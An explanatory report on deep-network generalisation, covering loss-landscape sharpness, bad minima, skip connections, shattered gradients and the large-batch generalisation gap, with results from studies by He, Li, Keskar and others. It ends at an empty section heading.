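# Why deeper neural networks can generalise poorly: loss-landscape sharpness, bad local minima and the large-batch generalisation gap

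## The argument in four steps and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means feeding the network examples with known answers and changing the weights little by little until the network's answers come close to the known ones. The network generalises if it also gives right answers on examples it did not train on, which is the aim of training.

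The weights are arranged in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before, and the number of layers is the network's depth. Greater depth has improved results in practice. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes networks of up to 152 layers, a group of which won that year's ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into a thousand classes. But adding layers to a network that already works can also make it worse on new data, and sometimes even on the training data.

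A common explanation starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. Picture the loss as a height, and every possible setting of the weights as a point on the ground below. The resulting surface is the loss landscape, and training is a walk downhill on it. The explanation then has four steps:

1. Adding layers makes the loss landscape rougher.
2. Training on a rough landscape ends in a bad minimum (a hollow whose floor lies well above the lowest point) or in a sharp one (a hollow with steep sides).
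3. Networks at sharp minima do worse on new data than networks at flat ones.
4. Deeper networks therefore generalise worse.

Different researchers tested these steps on different networks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) came closest to testing all four in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They plotted slices of the loss surface for image classifiers with 20, 56 and 110 layers, and in one family of networks the surface became chaotic as depth increased. The best-known evidence for step 3 comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), who varied batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) rather than depth in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Johannsen (2026) also varied batch size rather than depth in a recent restatement, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Going from step 3 to step 4 therefore requires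 assuming that sharpness caused by depth does the same harm as sharpness caused by the training method.

### Layers and training

The basic unit of a layer is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, inputs of 2, −1 and 3 with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 give a sum of −2.0. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU neuron would output 0 here. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

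Depth is the number of layers, not counting the inputs, so a network with five hidden layers and an output layer has a depth of six. Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Many of the experiments on depth use convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. In these networks, width is the number of filters per layer.

Training error is the share of mistakes the network makes on its training data, and test error is the share it makes on data it has not seen. Unlike these error rates, the loss also depends on how confident the network was in each answer, so it changes smoothly as the weights change. Training can therefore reduce the loss through a series of small changes to the weights.

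Gradient descent is the walk itself. At each step one computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient takes a slow pass through all the training data, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 50, an epoch contains 20 updates. Smaller batches give more updates per epoch, but each update is noisier.

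He and colleagues trained on ImageNet with batches of 256 images and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold whenever the error stopped falling. With 1.28 million training images, an epoch took 5,000 updates, so the longest runs, at 600,000 updates, lasted about 120 epochs.

The recipe included three more devices that recur throughout the debate over depth. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every update. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside each layer by their mean and spread over the current batch, which keeps them from fading away or blowing up as they pass through many layers. The skip connection, which made the paper famous, adds the input of a block of layers to its output, so a block that computes F(x) from its input x outputs F(x) + x. When the block's weights are all zero, it passes x along unchanged. Networks with skip connections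 are called residual networks, and those that just stack layers are called plain networks.

### Minima, saddle points and sharpness

A local minimum is a point lower than everything around it, and the global minimum is the lowest point. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of the function x·cos(πx) for x between −1 and 2. It has a shallow dip near x = −0.27, where its value is about −0.18, and a much deeper one near x = 1.09, where its value is about −1.05. The shallow dip is a bad local minimum because a gradient-descent run that starts close to it will settle there and miss the deeper one.

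A surface can also be level at a point that is not a minimum. For example, x² − y² is level at its centre but rises along x and falls along y, like a saddle, so this kind of point is called a saddle point.

The curvature of the loss distinguishes these cases. For a network with n weights, the second derivatives of the loss form an n-by-n matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors give n perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. At a point where the gradient is zero, if all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, the point is a saddle, as at the origin of x² − y², where the eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

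Sharpness is the size of the loss's curvatures at a minimum, which are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For example, a model with one weight w and loss ½k(w − 1)² has its minimum at w = 1, where the loss is zero for any positive k. The only eigenvalue is k. Moving w by 0.1 in either direction raises the loss by ½ × k × 0.01 = 0.005k, which is 0.005 when k = 1 and 0.5 when k = 100. Both minima fit the training data equally well, but only the one with k = 100 is sharp.

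The training loss of a network with many weights has many curvatures, and a single figure for sharpness leaves most of them out. In this report, "sharpness" alone means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, as in Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. If the curvatures are 20 in one direction and 1 in another, the sharpness is 20, even though a step of 0.1 from a minimum along the gentler direction raises the loss by only 0.005. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues state that they do not claim any link between this quantity and generalisation. Step 3 does not follow from the definition, and experiments could refute it.

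Other measures are in use. The oldest is the size of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays low. Keskar and colleagues search a small box around the minimum for the highest loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, analyse a close variant in which the box becomes a ball of radius ε, and for small ε it comes out at approximately

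(largest eigenvalue × ε²) / (2 × (1 + loss at the minimum))

For the one-weight example with ε = 0.1, this is again 0.005k, so the two measures agree there. They need not agree in general. Dinh and colleagues remark that the concept of a flat minimum "is not well defined", and show that one can make a ReLU network's minimum sharper without changing any of its outputs.

### Three failures that look alike

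People use "generalises poorly" to mean several different things. The figures in this table are invented to show the differences.

| Network (invented) | Batches | Training error | Test error | Train-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | small | 1% | 8% | 7 points |
| 60 layers, fits poorly | small | 12% | 18% | 6 points |
| 60 layers, fits well | small | 0% | 13% | 13 points |
| 20 layers, as in the first row | large | 1% | 12% | 11 points |

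The train-test gap is test error minus training error for one trained network. The network in the second row has the highest test error and the smallest gap. It does badly on new data because it did not fit its training data, so its high test error is not a failure to generalise. He and colleagues found the same problem in plain networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. This is odd because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass the signal through unchanged. Good weights therefore exist, but training does not reach them. Training might be stuck in a bad local minimum or, as He and colleagues suspected, progressing very slowly.

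In the third row the network fits its training data perfectly (researchers call such a network interpolating) but still tests worse than the shallower one. A bad minimum can't be the cause, since the training loss is about as low as it can go, so the explanation would have to be sharpness. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, found this pattern in real networks with more weights than they need to fit the data, where the test loss first fell and then rose as depth grew. They then derived the same U-shape for a linear model that stands in for a very wide convolutional network. The loss surface of linear regression has no bad local minima, and its curvature is the same at every point. Too much depth can therefore hurt test results even when no minimum is sharper than another, so a rise in test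 error with depth is not by itself evidence for steps 1 to 3.

The last row uses the same network as the first row and changes only the batch size, so the difference between them has nothing to do with depth. The four points of test accuracy lost are the large-batch gap. The papers usually call this the "generalization gap", a name that other authors use for the train-test gap, which causes much confusion.

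In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the deep plain networks with chaotic landscapes had worse training error as well as worse test error. This is good evidence that such networks are hard to train, but weaker evidence that sharp minima generalise badly, because part of the test error comes from poor fit to the training data.

### Why a flat minimum might generalise

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gives an early explanation of why the steepness of the training loss around a solution should affect performance on unseen data, based on how many digits are needed to write down the weights.

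If the loss ½k(w − 1)² from the earlier example may be as high as 0.005, the weight can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 when k = 1, but only between 0.99 and 1.01 when k = 100. The second range is ten times narrower, so stating the weight takes one more decimal digit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measure this precision in bits. Each bit halves the range of values a weight may take by recording which half contains it, and the halving continues until the remaining interval fits inside the tolerance, which they set by how much the network's outputs may change. Ten times the precision takes about 3.3 more bits. If Δw is the tolerance for one weight, the description length of the whole network is, up to a constant, the sum of −log₂ Δw over all its weights. Flat minima have larger tolerances and so shorter descriptions.

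The second half of the argument is the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. If someone already has the inputs to a set of examples, we could send them the answers one by one, or send a network together with corrections for its mistakes. If the second message is much shorter, the network must have captured some regularity in the data, since a list of memorised answers would save nothing. Unlike memorised answers, regularities tend to carry over to new examples.

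*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data even when the description of their weights was counted. This removes one objection to applying the principle to large modern networks, which is that they have too many weights to describe compactly. It leaves open whether the flatter of two such networks is better.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their idea by adding the description cost to the training loss, to steer gradient descent towards flat regions. In one task a small network had to separate two classes of points, given 200 training points, some with wrong labels. Because of this noise, no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and ten trained with the flatness term ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. Ordinary training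 kept adjusting the weights to fit the wrongly labelled points. The flatness term left only one hidden neuron active, which is all the task needs. The method also had the best average score on three tasks of predicting the German stock index, narrowly in the first (43.62 against 43.49 for weight decay) and by a wide margin in the third (21.26 against 12.97).

These results are encouraging for step 3, but the networks were very small. The stock-market and classification networks had a single hidden layer of 8, 9 or 20 neurons, so depth was not a factor. The method also switched off neurons and weights during training, so the gain may come as much from the smaller network as from the flatter minimum, although in the paper's theory the two are the same thing.

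The theory's preference for short descriptions helps only because real problems tend to have simple solutions, a premise one can doubt. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber themselves point out that if every possible rule linking inputs to answers were equally likely, no method could be expected to do better on new data than one that simply reduces training error. Dinh and colleagues also object that the formal proof rests on strong assumptions and approximations, including the assumption that the set of possible functions is discrete.

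The two authors also did not expect ordinary training to find flat minima unaided. They considered running it several times from random starting points and keeping the flattest result, but rejected the idea because they thought steepest descent moves away from flat regions. The later claim that small-batch SGD finds flat minima on its own because of its noise is separate and needs its own evidence.

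## The case that extra layers spoil the loss landscape

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument came from a puzzling result about training error. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) took an ImageNet classifier with nine convolutional layers and appended copies of its last layer. Four extra layers lowered the error on images outside the training set from 34.5% to 33.9%, but with eight it rose back to 34.2%. Training error rose too, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

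He and colleagues then compared plain networks of different depths. On ImageNet, the 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the held-out photographs and the 34-layer network misclassified 28.54%. The deeper network also had higher training error throughout training. The effect was much larger on CIFAR-10, where the error of a 110-layer plain network stayed above 60%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

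In theory this should not happen, because the extra layers could copy their input. A ReLU layer copies its input if each neuron has a weight of 1 on the corresponding input and 0 on all the others, since the incoming signals have already passed through a ReLU and so are never negative.

He et al. considered two ordinary explanations. One was vanishing gradients, where the gradient shrinks at every layer on its way back through the network until the early layers hardly learn. They thought this unlikely because their networks used batch normalisation and the gradients they measured had a healthy size. The other was that deep networks need longer to train, but three times as many updates did not remove the problem. A rough loss landscape would fit these observations, since the gradient can be large enough to follow without leading to the good weights.

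### Drawing the surface

A 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 has about 0.85 million weights, so nobody can plot its whole loss surface. Li and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the point where training ended. They made each slice as follows:

1. Train the network and record its final weights, θ.
2. Draw two random directions, δ and η. Each is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, one number for every weight.
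3. Rescale the directions filter by filter, so that the random numbers for each filter have the same length (the square root of the sum of their squares) as the trained filter itself.
4. Compute the training loss at θ + αδ + βη for a grid of values of α and β, and draw the contour lines.

Step 3 is filter normalisation, which rescales each filter's random numbers to the length of the trained filter. If a trained filter has length 2 and its random numbers have length 10, the random numbers shrink by a factor of five. A step of α = 1 then changes every filter by as much as its own length. Without this correction, two networks that compute the same function can look very different. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged, but a step of fixed size is now ten times smaller relative to the first layer's weights and ten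 times larger relative to the second's. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, turning on weight decay reversed which of two minima looked sharper in the uncorrected plots.

"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" (Li et al., 2018) plots the loss around the minima of networks with 20, 56 and 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without skip connections for 300 epochs in batches of 128. Without skip connections, the 20-layer network had a smooth bowl around its minimum. The 56-layer network's surface was full of bumps, and over large areas the downhill direction did not point towards the minimum. The 110-layer network's surface was even more irregular and rose steeply in every direction shown. With skip connections, the contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same size and shape at 110 layers as at 20.

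Their results for the same architectures, with the train-test gap added, were:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Training error | Test error | Train-test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, plain | 0.1 | 0.56% | 8.18% | 7.6 points |
| 20 layers, residual | 0.1 | 0.29% | 7.37% | 7.1 points |
| 56 layers, plain | 0.1 | 6.49% | 13.31% | 6.8 points |
| 56 layers, plain | 0.01 | 0.70% | 10.83% | 10.1 points |
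| 56 layers, residual | 0.1 | 0.05% | 5.89% | 5.8 points |
| 110 layers, plain | 0.01 | 8.73% | 16.44% | 7.7 points |
| 110 layers, residual | 0.1 | 0.04% | 5.79% | 5.7 points |

Width mattered as well. These networks are narrow, with only 16 filters per layer in their first part. When Li and colleagues gave the 56-layer network two, four or eight times as many filters, the landscape was no longer chaotic, and skip connections made the bowl around the minimum much wider. Flatter-looking minima consistently had lower test error. These plots therefore support a narrower version of step 1, that extra layers roughen the landscape of thin networks without skip connections.

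Li and colleagues could not train a plain network of 156 layers, even with very low learning rates. They suggest that training failed because of where it started. A network with ordinary random weights begins with a loss below 2.5. In the smooth landscapes, the bowl around the minimum rises to a loss of 4 or more, so a random start probably lies inside it. In the chaotic landscapes the bowl is shallower, and a random start probably lies outside it, where the gradient is of little use. This is a reasonable guess, but the plots cannot confirm it, because they are centred on the end of training and the paper also shows that a slice along random directions captures almost none of the path that training takes.

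### Gradients that cancel out

SGD averages the gradient over the examples in a batch. The average gives a clear signal if the examples push a weight in similar directions, but if 256 examples push equally hard in unrelated directions, most of the pushes cancel, and the average is only about a sixteenth as large as each one. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that depth makes the pushes unrelated in plain networks.

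"The Shattered Gradients Problem" begins with a toy network that has one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Before any training, the paper computes the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the derivatives at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

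The reason is a matter of counting. The gradient at a neuron L layers below the output is a sum over all the paths that lead from the neuron to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every neuron along it is active, meaning that its output is above zero. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that an input activates half the neurons in each layer and that two different inputs have a quarter of them in common, as coin flips would give. A path is then open for one input with probability (1/2)^L, and for both inputs with probability (1/4)^L. Since the weights are random, only the paths open for both inputs contribute to the correlation between the two gradients, which is

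(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1/2^L

At ten layers this is about 0.001, and at fifty it is about 10⁻¹⁵. Each gradient stays the same size because the usual random weights are scaled to make up for the closed paths. This would explain why He and colleagues measured gradients of a healthy size in networks that trained badly.

Batch normalisation contributes to the problem. Without it, most neurons in the deep layers of a plain network are active for every input or for none, so different inputs activate much the same paths. Batch normalisation makes most neurons active for about half the inputs. This makes better use of the neurons but brings the network close to the coin-flip assumption.

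If a block with a skip connection outputs F(x) + x, its derivative is F′(x) + 1. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives together, and with L blocks the product expands into 2^L terms, one for each route through or around the blocks. The route around every block always contributes a term of 1. In Balduzzi and colleagues' calculation, each block with a skip connection multiplies the correlation between gradients at different inputs by 3/4 instead of 1/2, which still leaves less than one in a million after 50 blocks. With batch normalisation inside the blocks, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L, which is roughly 0.14 at 50 blocks. The signal on the skip path grows as each block adds to it, while batch normalisation keeps the input to every block at the same scale, so later blocks change the signal by a smaller and smaller proportion.

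Balduzzi and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers. As depth increased, the average gradient over a batch shrank relative to the spread of gradients within the batch, and it shrank much faster in the plain networks than in the residual ones.

These calculations apply to networks before training, and the paper calls the effect of shattering on the rest of training an open problem. They also compare gradients at different inputs, whereas the loss landscape is a surface over weights. Shattered gradients can make SGD's steps unreliable even if that surface isn't rough, so the account explains the training failure but doesn't quite prove step 1.

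### The same landscape from a different starting point

If shattered gradients at the start of training are the problem, a better start should help even without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this by setting up each layer to start as a linear function. The layer receives both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with weights W and −W. Because W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = W·x, the ReLUs have no effect until training changes the weights so that they are no longer exact opposites. A linear network has the same gradient at every input, so its gradients don't shatter. On CIFAR-10, networks of up to 198 layers with this setup and no skip connections reached about the same test accuracy as residual networks. Ordinary plain networks got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers they did worse than a linear model, which scored 40%.

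Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, study a simplified residual network with no batch normalisation, where each skip connection passes over a single layer. Adding x to a layer's output is then the same as adding 1 to certain weights in that layer, so the residual network is a plain network with some weights shifted by 1, and the two have the same loss landscape. However, they start training at different points and end in different minima. From 20 to 44 layers, test error rose from 12.6% to 22.1% for the simplified plain networks, but only from 11.3% to 11.8% for the residual ones.

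This is a serious objection to the claim that skip connections smooth the landscape. In the simplified networks, the smooth region exists even without skip connections, but ordinary random weights start far away from it. Yu and Tomasi also found that the weights moved little during training compared with the shift of 1, so where a network starts largely determines where it ends. The exact equivalence does not cover the standard design, in which a skip connection passes over two or more layers with batch normalisation in between. In *Is the Skip Connection Provable to Reform the Neural Network Loss Landscape?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove that any bad local minima must be shallow in a different simplified design, a wide network with a skip connection.

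### What a two-dimensional slice can hide

A slice through a bowl-shaped surface is also bowl-shaped, so bumps in a slice prove that the full surface has bumps. But a slice can look like a smooth bowl even when the surface curves downward in a direction outside the slice. The chaotic pictures of deep plain networks are therefore more reliable evidence than the smooth pictures of residual networks.

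Li and colleagues checked for negative curvature that their plots might hide by computing the largest and the most negative Hessian eigenvalues at every point. Where the surface looked smooth, the negative curvature was very small compared with the positive. In DenseNet, a design in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, it was less than 1% of the positive curvature over a large area. The chaotic regions had strong negative curvature. The plots were also fairly repeatable. When they plotted the 56-layer plain network along new random directions, the surface changed in its details but stayed chaotic.

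Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) show in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that the curvature in a random slice depends, on average, on the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so many upward-curving directions can hide a few downward-curving ones. They took 10,000 random slices of a saddle-shaped test function, and only about 0.5% showed a saddle. They then looked at trained CIFAR-10 networks along the directions of greatest positive and negative curvature.

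For a 56-layer residual network, the largest and smallest eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4. The negative eigenvalue is 0.3% of the positive one in magnitude, which agrees with Li and colleagues' check. For a 121-layer DenseNet, the two eigenvalues were 1,937.5 and −109.1, a ratio of nearly 6%. The DenseNet's training had stopped at a saddle point that looked like a minimum in random slices. Böttcher and Wheeler moved along the downward direction and reached a training loss less than a tenth as high, but the loss on test images there was large.

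The figure of 5,007.9 also shows that a smooth-looking plot is a poor guide to sharpness in the sense used here. The random slices showed the residual network in a wide, round bowl, but its loss rose extremely fast in at least one direction. Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using the flatness of a random slice to judge how well a network will generalise.

### Learning rate and measured curvature

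The deeper plain networks also needed a lower learning rate. He and colleagues started all their CIFAR-10 plain networks at 0.1. Li and colleagues trained the 56-layer plain network at both 0.1 and 0.01, and the lower rate cut its training error from 6.49% to 0.70%, close to that of the 20-layer plain network. Much of the 56-layer network's failure to fit therefore came from the choice of learning rate. The lower rate did not fix the 110-layer network, which still had a training error of 8.73%.

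The two deep plain networks fail in different ways. The 110-layer network has a train-test gap of 7.7 points, almost the same as the 20-layer network's 7.6, so its extra test error is about equal to its extra training error and reflects a failure to fit. The 56-layer network trained at the lower learning rate fits the training data nearly as well as the 20-layer one but has 2.65 points more test error, which is the pattern step 4 requires. However, this is a single comparison, and the networks differ in learning rate as well as depth.

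Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, avoided part of this problem by trying several learning rates for each network and keeping the best result. They also measured curvature directly instead of judging it from pictures. Without skip connections, test error on CIFAR-10 still rose with depth, from 9.3% at 20 layers to 12.6% at 56. Removing the skip connections raised the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of the eigenvalues only slightly at each depth, though sharpness grew as the networks got deeper.

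Removing batch normalisation did much more damage. At 32 layers the sum of the eigenvalues reached about 10,000, compared with 2,000 for the standard network, and at 56 layers the network without batch normalisation failed to train. At 20 layers, though, it was flatter than the standard network (largest eigenvalue about 100, compared with 150) but had a higher test error (12.7%, compared with 8.0%).

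The small change in measured curvature is compatible with the dramatic change in Li and colleagues' plots, because Hessian eigenvalues describe the surface at the point where training stopped, while the plots extend far enough to change each filter by its own length. Depth without skip connections seems to spoil the wider region around the minimum much more than the minimum itself.

### Very deep networks since 2025

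Recent work on depth mostly concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word separately. Each layer normally has its own skip connection. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) reports the effect of removing one connection at a time. In models with 124 million weights, the average loss on unseen text was 4.58 with both connections, 6.04 without the one around the feed-forward layer, and 7.57 without the one around attention. The connection around attention was therefore the more important of the two.

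*Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) reports that earlier work on image transformers found the same imbalance. It also cites modified transformers that train without skip connections or normalisation but need about five times as many updates. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025), transformers with 2, 6 and 10 layers learned to classify the sentiment of sentences. With skip connections, training error fell as layers were added, whereas He and colleagues saw it rise in plain networks.

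Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, also looks for an explanation in the state of the network before training. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. In a plain network it is a product of one matrix per layer, and each multiplication tends to shrink some directions, until a change in the input can affect the output in only a few ways. The effective rank measures how many ways remain. In random networks with 48 blocks, the effective rank collapsed without skip connections. With a skip connection around every fourth block, it fell within each group of blocks and recovered at each connection. Everett reports that this rank, measured before training, predicts which networks will train on CIFAR-10.

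If the remedy leaves the blocks contributing too little compared with the skip path, the rank survives, but the network behaves like a collection of shallow networks side by side, and the layers no longer build on one another. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) gives a theory that predicts, for any depth, how strong the skip connections must be for a transformer to train. An analysis of linear networks in *On residual network depth* (2025) suggests that each block's contribution should shrink in proportion to 1/√depth. Everett points out that many leading language models nevertheless keep the blocks at full strength, perhaps because the stronger contribution helps in practice. These models have grown to hundreds of billions of weights or more, but their depth has stayed at around a hundred layers.

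Skip connections are not always necessary in very deep networks. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) notes that carefully chosen starting weights have allowed extremely deep convolutional networks to train without them. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives a recipe for transformers without skip connections, and describes competitive results from other researchers who chose the attention layers' starting weights carefully. It says that very deep versions remain hard to train.

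## The case that large batches find sharp minima, which generalise worse

Step 3 of the argument concerns networks that all fit their training data but differ in how steeply the loss rises around their minima. Testing it requires training the same network in two ways, one of which ends in a sharper minimum. Changing the batch size does this, and Keskar and colleagues studied it for a practical reason.

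Extra processors do little to speed up small-batch SGD, because each update has to wait for the one before it and processors can only share the work within a single batch. A batch of 5,000 examples gives them much more work to share than a batch of 256. In an idealised example from the paper, the large batch is ten times the size of the small one, and processors run at 100% efficiency on the large batch but 20% on the small one. The large-batch method then saves time if it needs fewer than half as many updates. But practitioners who tried large batches got worse test accuracy, even when the training loss was about the same.

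Keskar and colleagues consider four explanations for the generalisation gap. Large batches might cause overfitting, lead to saddle points, take the network to the minimum nearest its starting weights, or lead to a different kind of minimum from the one small batches find. They argue that large-batch runs stay near their starting weights and settle in sharp minima, while small-batch runs travel further and find flat ones.

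### Six networks and two batch sizes

The experiments use six classifiers, all with batch normalisation. Two are fully connected, meaning that every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. One of these has five hidden layers and classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST data set). The other has seven and sorts pieces of recorded speech into 1,973 classes (TIMIT). The remaining four come from training two convolutional designs separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. The shallow design has two convolutional layers and is modelled on the image classifier AlexNet. The deep one has thirteen and is modelled on a later classifier, VGG.

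Each network trained with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training data. That means 6,000 images for MNIST, 5,000 for the two CIFAR sets and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT. The optimiser was Adam, a variant of SGD that keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. Other optimisers, including ordinary SGD, gave similar results with large batches. There were five runs per setting from different random starting weights, and every run continued until the training loss stopped improving. The average accuracies were:

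| Network | Training, small batch | Training, large batch | Test, small batch | Test, large batch | Large-batch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66% | 99.92% | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 points |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 99.99% | 98.35% | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 points |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 99.66% | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 points |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 points |
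| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 99.56% | 99.88% | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 points |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 99.10% | 99.57% | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 points |

Large batches reduced test accuracy in all six cases, and the drop was always at least three times the spread between runs. Poor fit to the training data cannot explain the drop, since the large-batch networks got nearly all their training examples right, in three cases slightly more than the small-batch networks did. TIMIT is a partial exception, because its large-batch runs fitted the training data a little less well on average and varied a lot.

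Test accuracy also did not peak and then decline during training, the usual sign of training for too long, so stopping earlier would not have closed the gap between large-batch and small-batch test accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger, about 50 points for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, but Keskar and colleagues attributed it to the choice of network and did not study it.

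### Searching a small box for the highest loss

Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues for networks of this size was too expensive, so Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by a search. They drew a box around the final weights in which each weight w can move up or down by at most ε(|w| + 1). With ε = 0.001, a weight of 0 can move by 0.001 and a weight of 2 by 0.003. An optimiser then looks for the point in the box with the highest training loss, and

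sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

For example, if the loss is 0.1 at the solution and at most 0.65 in the box, the sharpness is 100 × 0.55 / 1.1 = 50. The search stops after ten iterations to save computing time, so the true maximum may be higher than the one it finds.

A high value could come from one freak direction. As a check, they repeated the search while letting the weights move only within a space spanned by 100 random directions. The results for ε = 0.001 were:

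| Network | Whole box, small batch | Whole box, large batch | Ratio | Random directions, small batch | Random directions, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.23 | 205.14 | 167 | 0.11 | 9.22 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 1.39 | 310.64 | 223 | 0.29 | 23.63 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 28.58 | 707.23 | 25 | 2.18 | 137.25 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 8.68 | 925.32 | 107 | 0.95 | 25.09 |
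| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 29.85 | 258.75 | 9 | 17.02 | 236.03 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 12.83 | 421.84 | 33 | 6.05 | 72.99 |

The large-batch minimum was sharper in every row, and at least 12 times sharper in the random directions. It was also sharper each time in a second set of searches, which used a box half the size.

A sharpness of 925 for the deep CIFAR-10 network after large-batch training means that the search found a loss above 9. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so changing each weight by a few thousandths at most turned a nearly perfect classifier into one far worse than guessing. After small-batch training, the same search raised the loss by less than 0.1.

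Such small changes can do so much damage because all the weights move at once. The deep network has about 14.7 million weights in its convolutional layers alone, so a corner of the box is at least √14,700,000 × 0.001 ≈ 3.8 from the centre, even though no single weight has moved far. The measure can also differ from the largest Hessian eigenvalue, because the effects of many moderately curved directions can add up in a box with millions of dimensions.

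A sharp minimum is steep in only some directions, however. When the loss was sampled around the large-batch solutions, it rose steeply within a subspace of roughly 5% of the dimensions and stayed fairly flat in most other directions.

The tables support step 3 within each network but not across the six, where the increase in sharpness is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. On MNIST, large batches made the minimum 167 times sharper and lowered accuracy by 0.22 points. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, they made it only 9 times sharper but lowered accuracy by 3.13 points. Some mismatch is expected, because the tasks differ in difficulty and MNIST leaves little room for accuracy to fall.

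### The line between two solutions

Keskar and colleagues also drew a straight line through the two solutions for each network. If x_s holds the weights after small-batch training and x_l the weights after large-batch training, they computed the loss and accuracy at

(1 − α) x_s + α x_l

for values of α from −1 to 2. The small-batch solution is at α = 0 and the large-batch one at α = 1. On both training and test data, the loss climbed much faster around the large-batch end. A curved path between the two solutions gave the same picture.

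These plots do not correct for the size of the weights, so Li and colleagues' warning about uncorrected plots applies to them.

The plotting code raises a second concern, which is that its large-batch runs make far fewer weight updates. The instructions that Keskar and colleagues published with the code give batch sizes of 256 and 5,000 for the convolutional networks. In *plot_parametric_plot.py*, a copy of the script on GitHub, both kinds of training start from the same random weights and run for 20 epochs with Adam's default settings. With 50,000 training images, this comes to about 3,900 updates with small batches and 200 with large ones, at the same learning rate. This objection does not apply directly to the accuracy and sharpness tables, which come from runs that continued until the loss stopped improving. But Hoffer and colleagues later argued in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017)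 that the large-batch gap comes from the smaller number of updates and not from the batch size itself.

### Noise as a way out of narrow valleys

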